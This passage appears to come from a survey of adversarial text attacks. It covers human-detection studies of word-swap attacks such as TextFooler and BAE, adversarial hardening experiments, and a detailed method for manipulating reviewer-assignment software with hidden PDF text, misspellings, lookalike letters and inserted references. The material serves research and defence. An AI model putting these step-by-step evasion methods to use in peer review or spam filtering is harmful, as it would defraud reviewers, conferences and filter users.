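With these invented figures, the clumsy version is a real threat because it triples the number of victims, even though its wording puts off three quarters of the people who would otherwise have responded. The careful version gets past the filter half as often but brings in twice as many responses, so attack success rate alone would wrongly rank the clumsy version higher. For phishing and reviews, unobtrusiveness is best treated as one factor in the attacker's return rather than a requirement for every attack.

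The formula doesn't suit an author who alters a paper submitted for review. The author has one submission and will be penalized if the alteration is discovered, whereas a spammer whose email is deleted faces no such penalty. The author therefore needs a high chance of escaping notice, and may reasonably choose not to attack if the changes would be easy to spot.

The trade-off has also become easier for attackers since 2022. Chen and colleagues thought paraphrase attacks were unlikely in practice because they require a paraphrasing model. Today anyone can ask a chatbot to reword an email, so producing a fluent paraphrase no longer takes much skill or effort.

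### Training on unrealistic examples

Defenders also have a reason to care whether altered text is realistic. A common defence is adversarial hardening, which trains the classifier on altered examples with their correct labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* accepts invalid words and broken syntax only for this purpose. Unrealistic examples are faster to produce, so if they work as well as realistic ones, defenders can save a lot of time.

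*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on text, network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and Windows malware. The difference in speed was largest for malware, where a realistic example took 45.3 seconds to generate and an unrealistic one took 0.002. The difference was small for text, where TextFooler (realistic) took 0.7 seconds and DeepWordBug (unrealistic) took 0.15.

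Dyrmishi and colleagues judged the realism of text attacks by the four conditions of Morris and colleagues, which cover meaning, grammar, overlap and non-suspicion. They counted TextFooler and PWWS as realistic because both replace words with synonyms, and DeepWordBug as unrealistic because it misspells words, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". To check this, they ran spelling correction on the successful adversarial examples, which eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's and 7.31% of TextFooler's.

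They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three collections of text. Each hardened classifier went through the ordinary training texts once and then through altered versions of them four times. The table gives the share of texts that each classifier labelled correctly:

| Texts | Altered texts in training | Ordinary texts | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
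| film-review sentences | none | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| | TextFooler | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| tweets, offensive or not | none | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.11% | 19.2% | 28.01% |
| | TextFooler | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| news stories | none | 89.6% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

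Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on TextFooler's examples. The comparison is fairer under PWWS, an attack that neither hardened classifier had trained on. Against PWWS, the misspellings brought between 36% and 56% of the improvement that TextFooler's examples did. Even the best hardened classifier mislabelled more than half of the texts under attack. Training on misspellings also lowered accuracy on ordinary tweets by almost four percentage points, the kind of loss that Gilmer and colleagues warn about, although Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect on ordinary texts negligible.

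Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the training from five passes to 20, which quadrupled the number of misspelled examples, but saw no further benefit. To find out why, they compared the vectors that the classifier computes for the altered texts just before it chooses a label. The misspelling attack and TextFooler moved the vectors in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets, which may explain why training on misspellings gave some protection. But TextFooler's examples were more spread out, so that training left some regions uncovered. Part of this difference may come from the measure of spread, which adds up the distances from the centre instead of averaging them. An attack that succeeds on more texts can therefore score higher even if its examples are no more spread out.

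The other two cases show that realism isn't always necessary. On botnet traffic, a standard gradient attack produced vectors that all violated the rules of real traffic. Training on them still raised accuracy against a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, including one where it had been 0%. In the malware case, unrealistic examples helped little or not at all. They moved the vectors in different directions than the realistic examples did, and by much less.

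The label "realistic" is questionable for the text attacks. Spelling correction can't detect an awkward synonym, because the synonym is spelled correctly. In the later survey by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, people suspected 60.3% of the texts from nine word-swapping attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, of being computer-altered. The experiment therefore compares training on misspellings with training on synonyms, and tests both only against synonyms. As in the spam tests by Salman and colleagues, the training examples may have helped because they resembled the attack rather than because they were realistic.

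A defender should therefore train on the edits that attackers are likely to use, even if those edits fail the four conditions. For a site that moderates abusive posts, these include misspellings. Chen and colleagues found that DeepWordBug and ROCKET, which misspell words, consistently did better than word-swapping attacks against existing defences, many of which focus on synonym swaps.

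## What readers notice: experiments with altered sentences and reviews

Whether altered text passes as ordinary depends on its readers, so several research groups have shown people altered film and business reviews and asked what they noticed. The results vary widely, partly because some people are quicker than others to suspect any text, altered or not.

### How to test whether readers can tell

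An experimenter mixes altered texts with originals from the same source and shows them one at a time to readers, who label each one "original" or "altered". No reader should see both versions of the same text, because comparing them would reveal the edit.

The hit rate H is the share of altered texts that readers call altered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of originals that they call altered. The hit rate alone can mislead, as four invented readers show:

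| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers in an even mix | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trusting | 30% | 6% | 62% | 1.0 |
| neutral | 60% | 22% | 69% | 1.0 |
| distrustful | 85% | 50% | 67.5% | 1.0 |
| guessing | 85% | 85% | 50% | 0 |

The distrustful and guessing readers have the same hit rate, but the guessing reader can't tell the texts apart at all. The trusting reader catches far fewer altered texts than the distrustful one, yet is just as good at distinguishing them from originals. The last column measures this ability:

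d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every text strikes the reader as more or less odd and that the reader answers "altered" above some personal cutoff. A lower cutoff raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. With a d′ of 1, a reader who sees one altered text and one original picks out the altered one about 76% of the time. The values of d′ below follow from published rates that pool many readers and texts, so they are approximate.

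Warning readers can lower their cutoff. It may also make them read more closely, which would raise d′. Either effect would give them a higher hit rate than shoppers who skim reviews without a warning.

A small test can easily miss a real difference. If readers label 40 of 100 altered texts and 30 of 100 originals as altered, the difference of 10 percentage points isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +23 points. Readers could be noticing nothing or a great deal. To support a claim that readers can't tell, the experimenter has to decide in advance how small a difference would not matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With rates near 30%, this takes about 650 independent judgments of altered texts and as many of originals, even if the two observed rates are identical.

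Studies that show both versions side by side need a control too. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) had crowd workers rate how similar altered texts were to their originals, and included pairs of identical originals as a control. The rating for identical pairs is the best score an attack could be expected to get from these workers. The paper suggests that it is harder to tell whether two texts are identical with long film reviews than with short news stories.

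### Film-review sentences altered by TextFooler

Morris and colleagues tested whether people can spot sentences altered by TextFooler, which replaces important words with similar ones. They showed crowd workers 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 originals, and collected ten judgments on whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

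The 69.2% figure combines a hit rate of 57.0% with a false-alarm rate of 18.6%, which together give a d′ of 1.07. Tonni and colleagues later misreported it as the share of altered sentences that the workers caught, but the workers missed 43% of them. One reason for the false alarms may be that the collection stores its reviews in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, which makes even the originals look slightly odd.

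The averages combine very different results for individual sentences. Nine of ten workers accepted a sentence in which TextFooler had changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular". Seven of ten caught one in which "paper thin supporting characters" had become "paper lean favours qualities". On a sentence with the words "tearjerker" and "brogue", the workers split five to five over both the altered version and the original.

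When the workers called a sentence altered, they were right 75.4% of the time, but this figure was so high only because half the sentences were altered. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews on a website are altered, and readers perform as the workers did in the test. They would flag 57 altered reviews and about 1,840 genuine ones, so only 3% of the flagged reviews would be altered. The site couldn't simply delete every review a reader flags, although the altered reviews would still lose credibility with more than half of their readers.

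The workers' accuracy fell to 58.8% on sentences from TFAdjusted, the version of TextFooler with strict checks on meaning and grammar. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.44 if both kinds of error were equally common. Replacing the word-by-word search with a genetic one lowered accuracy slightly further, to 56.9%. The strict checks therefore made the edits much harder to notice, but, as described earlier, they also made most attempts fail.

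### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 378 adults. They recruited 178 through university networks and sites such as LinkedIn, and the rest through the survey platform Prolific. They point out that most papers introducing an attack had tested it on very few people, for example two for TextFooler and three for BAE.

The texts were English film and business reviews of up to 50 words, from three collections used for sentiment classification. Every altered text had fooled a DistilBERT classifier and came from one of nine attacks that swap words. Seven of these attacks appeared in earlier sections: BAE, BERT-Attack, CLARE, PWWS, TextFooler, particle-swarm search and a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. The other two are IGA, another genetic attack, and an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues that changes one word at a time.

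The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants read five altered texts and five originals, one at a time. They labelled each as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they chose "computer-altered", they marked the words they suspected.
2. They read four more altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed, and had to pick exactly that many.
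3. They saw the same four texts beside their originals and judged whether the changes had introduced grammar errors or altered the meaning.

Participants mislabelled 28.14% of the altered texts, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would assign that share to a different class. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points of the errors.

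Participants called 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals computer-altered. These rates give a d′ of 1.05 and, if half the texts were altered, an accuracy of 69.5%. Both figures are almost the same as in the test by Morris and colleagues.

The table gives the results for each attack. The d′ values use the overall false-alarm rate, and the share of words found comes from the second part of the questionnaire.

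| Texts | Correct label | Called altered | d′ | Altered words found | Clarity (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| genetic, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 0.70 | 46.3% | 3.06 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 0.81 | 45.3% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 0.94 | 39.4% | 2.88 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 1.02 | 57.8% | 2.70 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 1.08 | 54.7% | 2.72 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 1.15 | 44.3% | 2.40 |
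| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 63.9% | 1.15 | 65.9% | 2.71 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 1.19 | 63.7% | 2.26 |
| particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.27 | 54.7% | 2.34 |
| all altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 1.05 | 52.4% | 2.60 |
| originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | | | 3.44 |

BAE and CLARE aroused less suspicion than most of the other attacks, but people labelled their texts barely more accurately than if they had guessed. Both attacks take their words from a language model, and a word that fits the sentence can still reverse the review's verdict, so readers misjudge the review without noticing anything odd. A low suspicion rate is therefore little use to an attacker unless readers also give the text its original label. If suspicion and wrong labels were independent, about 29% of all the altered texts would keep their label and escape suspicion, compared with about 70% of the originals.

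For four attacks, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from the share for originals, but this is only weak evidence that those attacks preserve the label. For example, the share for the faster genetic attack was 84.2% in 101 judgments, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 91%. The true share could match that of the originals or be almost 12 points lower.

Participants who knew how many words had been changed found 52.38% of them. This is about twice what random guessing would have found, since the attacks had changed roughly a quarter of the words in these texts on average. In the first part, where participants didn't know the number, they found 45.28%, but this figure covers only texts they had already called altered.

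### What makes a text look altered

The less clear participants found the meaning of an altered text, the more often they suspected that a computer had altered it. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", 75.7% of the "barely clear" ones, 56.7% of the "almost clear" ones, and 25.5% of the "very clear" ones. The last figure is close to the 21.4% for originals. However, the same person gave both answers about each text, so a reader who had already decided that a computer had altered it may have rated it as less clear.

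As the share of changed words rose, readers also grew more suspicious of the text and found it less clear. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no such relationship with how often people labelled the text correctly, or with the share of changed words they spotted. A text's label may stay the same after many harmless swaps but can change after a single swap of "good" for "bad".

Larger edits look more suspicious, so the 60.3% probably also overstates how suspicious these attacks usually look. To compare small and large edits, Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across edit sizes, up to 40% of the words. Almost 80% of the judgments on TextFooler were of texts with more than 20% of their words changed, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported that it changed an average of 16.7% of the words in film-review sentences. Both genetic attacks changed at most 20% of the words, which gave them an advantage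 over the other seven attacks.

The results on grammar are puzzling. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none. People also seemed to find fewer errors in heavily edited texts, although the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. They found the most errors in CLARE's texts when reading them alone, but the fewest new errors when they also saw the originals. The reverse was true for BERT-Attack.

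A mistake in coding the answers would explain all of this. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that the reader saw no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, then faulty grammar actually made readers more suspicious and larger edits introduced more errors, as one would expect. This is a conjecture, but anyone can check it because the answers are public. Until somebody does, the study is poor evidence for its claim that perceived grammar errors don't make a text look less natural.

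Language proficiency had little effect on labeling accuracy, with all three groups labeling between 70.7% and 72.6% of altered texts correctly. People with professional proficiency identified 64.6% of the altered texts as altered, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited working proficiency. The paper interprets this as greater accuracy, but it gives no false-alarm rates for the three groups, so the professional group may simply have been more suspicious of all texts. Native speakers reported errors introduced by the attacks in 45.0% of the side-by-side comparisons, compared with 31.7% for people with limited working proficiency.

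### Typing errors, word swaps and degrees of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate film-review sentences from 1, "very confident" that a human had written the text without computer alteration, to 5, "very confident" that a computer had altered it. Unlike a yes-or-no question, this scale distinguishes faint doubt from certainty. The study used 603 original sentences and 603 from each of four attacks. One of these, a 2019 attack by Pruthi and colleagues, misspells words by swapping, dropping or adding letters or by imitating keyboard slips.

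| Sentences | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| originals | 2.05 | 17.1% | |
| genetic attack | 2.23 | 21.6% | 0.16 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21.2% | 0.15 |
| misspellings | 2.55 | 30.0% | 0.43 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35.3% | 0.57 |

The difference between the misspellings and TextFooler's word swaps, mentioned earlier, is statistically significant. BAE's word swaps were slightly more suspicious than the misspellings, so neither kind of edit is always safer. Readers also disagreed most about the misspellings and BAE's swaps, probably because some of these edits stand out only to certain people.

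TextFooler and the genetic attack both had higher averages than the originals, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.07. A slightly larger sample might well have confirmed them, so it would be a mistake to call text altered by these attacks indistinguishable from human writing.

When Tonni and colleagues convert the ratings into yes-or-no answers, the false-alarm rate is essential for interpreting the results. If only a 4 or 5 counts as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered sentences. If anything above 1 counts, they suspected 71%, which Tonni and colleagues consider closer to the 60.3% in the earlier study. But with that looser cutoff, readers also suspected 61% of the originals, so d′ is only 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the stricter cutoff.

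Readers agreed only slightly. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating to just 43. Tonni and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance from the middle of the three ratings, which can range from 0 to 1.33, and obtained 0.61. If the three people had chosen ratings independently, with the same overall preference for low ratings, the figure would have been about 0.70. Three native speakers among the researchers' colleagues, who didn't know the purpose of the study, agreed no better.

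Tonni and colleagues also tested a stronger warning. In the main survey, readers didn't know that four fifths of the sentences were altered. When a smaller group learned that altered sentences outnumbered originals, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Tonni and colleagues conclude that the information made little difference.

However, the warning affected ratings of the originals more than ratings of the altered sentences. With the warning, the share of originals rated 4 or 5 rose from 17.1% to 25.8%, while the share of altered sentences rose only from 27.0% to 31.4%. As a result, d′ fell from 0.34 to 0.16. The smaller survey had only 151 ratings of originals, so this fall may be due to chance. Still, the warning seems to have made readers more suspicious in general, and there is no sign that it helped them find the altered texts.

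The three studies disagree more about particular attacks than about altered text as a whole. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues found the genetic attack the least suspicious, and it nearly tied for least suspicious in the ratings by Tonni and colleagues. BAE was among the least suspicious in the first of these studies and the most suspicious in the second, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. TextFooler's film-review sentences gave a d′ of 1.07 in the test by Morris and colleagues but only 0.15 here, a wider gap than between any two attacks within one study.

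The number of edits per sentence may have differed between the studies. Context may also have mattered, since readers in Tonni and colleagues' study saw TextFooler's sentences among misspellings and BAE's clumsier swaps, which could have made them look normal by comparison. Suspicion rates from different surveys therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same attack on the same kind of text.

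### Predicting suspicion and using the prediction

Tonni and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute for human ratings of suspicion. Eleven existing measures of text similarity, including BLEURT and three variants of BERTScore, had correlations between −0.14 and 0.02 with those ratings, so they are almost useless for predicting whether a text looks tampered with.

They then trained a scorer to predict the ratings. It averages the predictions of a BERT model that reads the text and a second model that uses 322 numbers, including the share of words changed, outputs from programs that detect adversarial text, grammar scores and a suspicion score from GPT-4. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the ratings, accounting for about 27% of the variation. Readers agreed so little that no scorer could come close to a perfect result. The scorer did best on originals (0.50) and misspellings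 (0.49), worse on TextFooler (0.37), and worst on BAE (0.15), the attack that people found most suspicious.

GPT-4's score improved some of the models, but GPT-4 was better at detecting alterations than at predicting what people would suspect. It could also be wrong about originals. For example, it gave a 4 to a genuine sentence about a film that leaves people "yawning with admiration", because people rarely yawn at what they admire.

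Finally, Tonni and colleagues added the scorer to TextFooler as an extra constraint, so that the attack rejected any version with a predicted suspicion rating above 2.5. This guided attack found a less suspicious version for 42 of the 61 sentences that had exceeded the limit. The researchers discarded versions with implausibly low scores, which left 23 pairs of guided and unguided versions to test on new readers. Five people saw each pair and chose the sentence that looked more human. The majority chose the guided version in 18 of the 23 pairs, a result unlikely by chance (p = 0.011). When other readers rated the sentences separately, the average rating was 2.61 for the unguided versions and 2.26 for the guided ones.

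This made TextFooler's worst sentences as suspicious as its usual ones, but still more suspicious than the originals. Some of the improved sentences are still strange. In one, "seems to pursue silent film representation" became "seems to undertaken silent image representation", and readers preferred it by three votes to two only because the alternative was "seems to sues". The experiment shows that an attacker can reduce suspicion without asking a person about each candidate, though with 23 pairs the size of the benefit is uncertain.

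### Whether people choose better words than programs

If altered texts look odd because programs choose words badly, people should do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, with 43 crowd workers and 170 film reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each round of changes they saw how a RoBERTa classifier responded, and the interface highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. Four automated attacks altered the same reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of each text from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had changed it.

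| Words chosen by | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment | Loss of naturalness | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| people | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

The columns after the success rate cover only texts that fooled the classifier, and the last two cover only those that also kept their sentiment. Loss of naturalness is the original's rating minus the altered version's, so the genetic attack's negative value means its texts were rated slightly more natural than their originals.

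People did surprisingly badly, producing a valid attack in only about 28% of attempts. Of the attempts that fooled the classifier, 42% also changed the review's sentiment and so did not count. The workers fooled the classifier more often without the restrictions, succeeding 86% of the time when they could choose any replacement words and 80% when they could write the whole review themselves. Researchers with experience in language processing tried the restricted task separately and succeeded less often than the crowd workers. The restriction to single words therefore seems to explain much of the difficulty, and Mozes and colleagues suggest giving attackers more freedom to rephrase.

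The workers' advantage over the attacks was that they needed fewer queries, about 11 (not counting those behind the highlighting) compared with hundreds or thousands. This matters if a website blocks users who submit too many versions of a review. But the workers were slow, taking nearly two hours on average for four reviews.

Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between the successful human texts and those of any attack, but their data are too imprecise to show that the two are similar, as they claim. The estimated advantage of the genetic attack over people was 0.55 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.12 in favour of people to 1.22 in favour of the attack. That interval includes effects larger than 0.8, which is conventionally considered large. The intervals were wide partly because few human texts had passed both earlier tests, and partly because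 the researchers set a strict standard to account for making many comparisons.

Readers of a longer review can overlook a reversed word. In one example, the original review called a film "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest", TextFooler to "neatest", and particle-swarm search to "deepest". The two automatic versions turn the phrase into praise, yet readers gave both the lowest possible sentiment rating and found them nearly as natural as the original. The rest of the review was still hostile, and readers apparently judged it as a whole.

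This may be why the same attacks preserved the label better in the study by Mozes and colleagues than in the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues. For both BAE and particle-swarm search, 82% of the altered texts kept their label, compared with 55.4% and 63.5% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. That study used no text longer than 50 words, which gives readers less context for correcting a misleading word. The studies also counted differently. Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings per text and dropped texts whose average was exactly neutral.

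### Other kinds of text and newer attacks

All these experiments used English reviews, mostly short and informal, in which readers expect careless writing. Mozes and colleagues expect suitable replacements to be harder to find in journalism or academic prose. *LBA* provides some support for this, using GPT-4o to judge the fluency of altered texts. GPT-4o accepted between 28.4% and 38.0% of altered film reviews, depending on the attack, but only 9.7% to 13.7% of the news stories altered by three of the same attacks. Human readers might not reject the same texts.

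A long text provides more context, which hides the effect of a wrong word on the meaning, but it may also need more edits, and one conspicuous edit can be enough to raise suspicion. If readers have a 10% chance of noticing each edit, independently of the others, they notice at least one of two edits 19% of the time and at least one of ten 65% of the time.

The attacks in the three suspicion studies date from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots that could reword a review were widely available. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), people judged texts from LLM-Attack, which uses a large language model, alongside texts from TextFooler and BAE. They judged more than half of TextFooler's texts to be computer-altered and found LLM-Attack's texts the most natural of the three. GPT-4's ratings agreed with theirs. The comparison covered only texts that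 had fooled a BERT classifier, so it does not measure how often each attack succeeds.

The evidence from 2024 and 2025 is less clear. For *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, two linguists compared the rewriting attack TREPAT with an older attack on 350 texts, choosing which version better kept the meaning and which sounded more natural. TREPAT's texts sounded more natural on propaganda, rumours and partisan news, but not on short factual claims, and its advantage in naturalness was smaller than its advantage in meaning. The linguists agreed on only 63% of the naturalness judgments. *Q-FAKER* reports that its generated texts read naturally, but it relied on only four human raters. In both studies, people compared altered texts with each other or rated them on a scale, which doesn't show whether readers would pick them out when mixed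 with originals.

Research on machine paraphrasing comes closer to such a test. In a study reprinted in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues used the language models T5 and GPT-3 to paraphrase passages from scientific articles, student theses and Wikipedia. The 105 participants identified machine-paraphrased text with an average accuracy of 53%, hardly better than chance. GPT-3's paraphrases scored about as well as the originals for quality, with a fluency score of 4.2 out of 5. These models are several generations old, and newer ones probably write at least as fluently.

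But readers have also gained experience. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detect machine-generated articles accurately, even when a language model has paraphrased the articles sentence by sentence, with instructions to sound human, or has tried to "humanize" them. An average over all participants can therefore hide a minority who notice a great deal. If an attacker's text reaches many readers, one experienced reader can warn the others.

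Neither paraphrasing study tested texts written to fool a classifier, and recognising a language model's style is different from recognising tampering. Testing whether readers notice the attack itself would require showing them a mix of adversarial rewrites and ordinary rewrites by the same model. If readers flagged both equally often, with enough judgments to rule out a meaningful difference, they would be reacting to the model's style rather than the attack.

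## Altering a whole document: scientific papers and reviewer assignment

A scientific paper is harder to alter unobtrusively than a sentence or a short review. It contains thousands of words, so a few word swaps barely change its vector, and its readers are experts. *No more Reviewer #2* (Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues, 2023) altered whole papers to manipulate software that assigns submissions to reviewers. An author might want the software to pick a friend who has promised a good review, or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject well enough to find the flaws.

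### How the software ranks reviewers

Many conferences let reviewers bid for the submissions they want to read, but this becomes impractical with thousands of papers. Eisenhofer and colleagues calculate that reading 10,000 titles at three seconds each takes about eight hours. Conferences therefore use programs that compare each submission with the reviewers' own publications. The most widely used program at the time, the Toronto Paper Matching System, isn't open source, so Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked Autobid, an open-source program with the same design. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy used Autobid in 2017 and 2018.

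Autobid extracts the text from the PDF, converts it to lower case, drops stop words and reduces the remaining words to their stems. The feature vector x holds the count of each stem. A topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), then reduces these thousands of counts to a topic mixture, θ(x), which gives the document's shares of a limited number of topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. One topic may give high probabilities to "key" and "cipher", another to "code" and "analysis". LDA assumes that each word in a document was produced by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. Under this assumption, it estimates θ(x) from the word counts.

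The program does the same for each reviewer r, using an archive A_r of the reviewer's past papers. It then multiplies the two shares of each topic and adds up the products:

b(r, x) = θ(A_r) · θ(x).

The final step assigns reviewers to maximize the total score, within limits on the number of reviewers per paper and papers per reviewer.

In this invented example, each paper gets the two reviewers with the highest scores. The submission starts as 10% cryptography, 60% program analysis and 30% machine learning. The author then reduces program analysis to 40% and increases machine learning to 50%.

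| Reviewer | Cryptography | Program analysis | Machine learning | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The author wanted to replace reviewer B with C and keep A. The change moves C into the top two but helps D even more, so A drops out. To fool a spam filter, an attacker only has to get a message across one boundary, whereas this author has to move one reviewer past others with overlapping interests.

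### Searching word counts without a gradient

LDA estimates the topic mixture by repeated approximation, so an attacker has no gradient that shows how each word count affects the ranking. Eisenhofer and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhou and colleagues that manipulating this estimate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A single word has little effect on the estimate, so the attacker has to change many words.

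The researchers therefore used a beam search. When the attacker knows the whole system, the search for one wanted reviewer works as follows:

1. It lists up to 5,000 words that are typical of each reviewer, according to the topic model.
2. It compares the wanted reviewer's list with those of rivals who are close in the ranking. It looks for words that only the wanted reviewer's list contains, and for words that all the rivals' lists contain but the wanted reviewer's doesn't.
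3. It creates candidates by adding 128 words of the first kind or removing 128 of the second.
4. It computes the ranking for each candidate and keeps eight, partly at random but with a preference for the better ones.
5. It repeats these steps until the wanted reviewer ranks high enough.

To compare candidates, the search gives each a loss, which it tries to reduce. For a reviewer the author wants, the loss is

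rank × (1 − score).

A desired reviewer in seventh place with a score of 0.37 contributes 7 × (1 − 0.37) = 4.41 to the loss. If a candidate alteration lifts this reviewer to fifth place with a score of 0.40, the contribution falls to 3.00. For a reviewer the author wants to avoid, the loss is the number of places above tenth multiplied by the reviewer's lead in score over the reviewer in tenth place. Once the ranking is right, the search looks for a wider margin, so that small errors don't undo the result.

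### Alternating between the numbers and the paper

The search produces a feature change δ, a list of words to add and remove. The attacker then has to make these changes in the paper, which also produces side-effect features η, the unplanned changes to the vector. Eisenhofer and colleagues deal with them by alternating between the two spaces:

1. Calculate a feature change δ from the current vector.
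2. Edit the paper to produce as much of δ as possible.
3. Extract the text again and compute the new vector, which includes the side effects.
4. If the ranking is still wrong, start the next calculation from the new vector.

Suppose the search returns a target of three more occurrences of "fuzzing", a software testing method, and four fewer of "cipher". The author adds a reference with "fuzzing" in its title, which also adds its authors' names and the conference name. The author misspells "cipher" twice, but the other two occurrences are in a program listing, where the editing software can't make the change. The next search starts from the word counts of this partly edited paper, so it accounts for the added names and can look for other ways to correct the ranking.

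The editing software also keeps a list of words it couldn't change, and the next search excludes them. For example, it can't put lookalike letters in a program listing or hidden text in a caption or section heading. LaTeX, the typesetting system in which the papers are written, has so many extension packages that it would be difficult to predict every restriction, so the attack discovers them by trying edits. In the formal account, it gradually adjusts the feature-space constraints Ω to the particular paper.

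Some side effects helped the attacker. An added reference could contain the names of a desired reviewer's co-authors or words from related titles, which raised that reviewer's rank further. Such effects are hard to predict, so recomputing the vector after each round is safer than estimating them in advance.

### Six kinds of edit

| Edit | Adds or removes words | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| references | adds | cite real publications that contain the wanted words, or insert three wanted words into a real entry |
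| synonyms | both | swap words that have similar embeddings and the same part of speech |
| misspellings | removes | use common errors such as "appearence", or else swap or delete letters |
| generated text | adds | have a language model continue the related-work or discussion section |
| lookalike characters | removes | replace one letter in a word |
| hidden text | both | attach invisible alternative text to a visible word |

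The synonyms come from embeddings trained on 11,770 security papers, so they suit the field better than synonyms from a general thesaurus. The researchers also trained the language model, a small version of OPT, on these papers. They admit that its sentences weren't always plausible and expect a real attacker to edit them by hand.

The hidden text uses a PDF feature intended for accessibility. The page displays the original word, but the extraction program reads the alternative text. The attack usually attaches added words to a stop word such as "the", which Autobid would drop anyway. Stemming also helps the attacker. For example, "attacker" and "attackable" have the same stem, so editing either one lowers the same count.

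The base edit budget allowed 25 real references, five references with inserted words, 25 synonyms, 20 misspellings and about ten requested words in generated text. The researchers set no limit on hidden text because it doesn't change the visible page. They consider all the visible edits deniable, including the references. This is doubtful for the references with inserted words, because an author can't easily explain citing a publication that doesn't exist. The researchers recommend software that checks citations against a bibliographic database as a defence, and it could find these entries.

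### How often the attack succeeded

Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated the assignment for the 2022 IEEE symposium, using its real committee of 165 reviewers and assigning five to each paper. They didn't have the submissions, so they used 32 accepted papers whose LaTeX source was public. To keep the assignments believable, they tried to select only reviewers who ranked sixth to tenth for a paper and reject only those who ranked first to fifth. They didn't try, for example, to send a program analysis paper to a cryptographer.

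In the first test, the attacker knew the whole system and could use unlimited hidden text. The attack succeeded in 99.7% of cases, usually within a few minutes:

| Goal | Changed words | Share of an average paper (7,649 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| select a reviewer | 704 | 9% |
| reject a reviewer | 1,032 | 13% |
| replace one reviewer with another | 2,059 | 27% |

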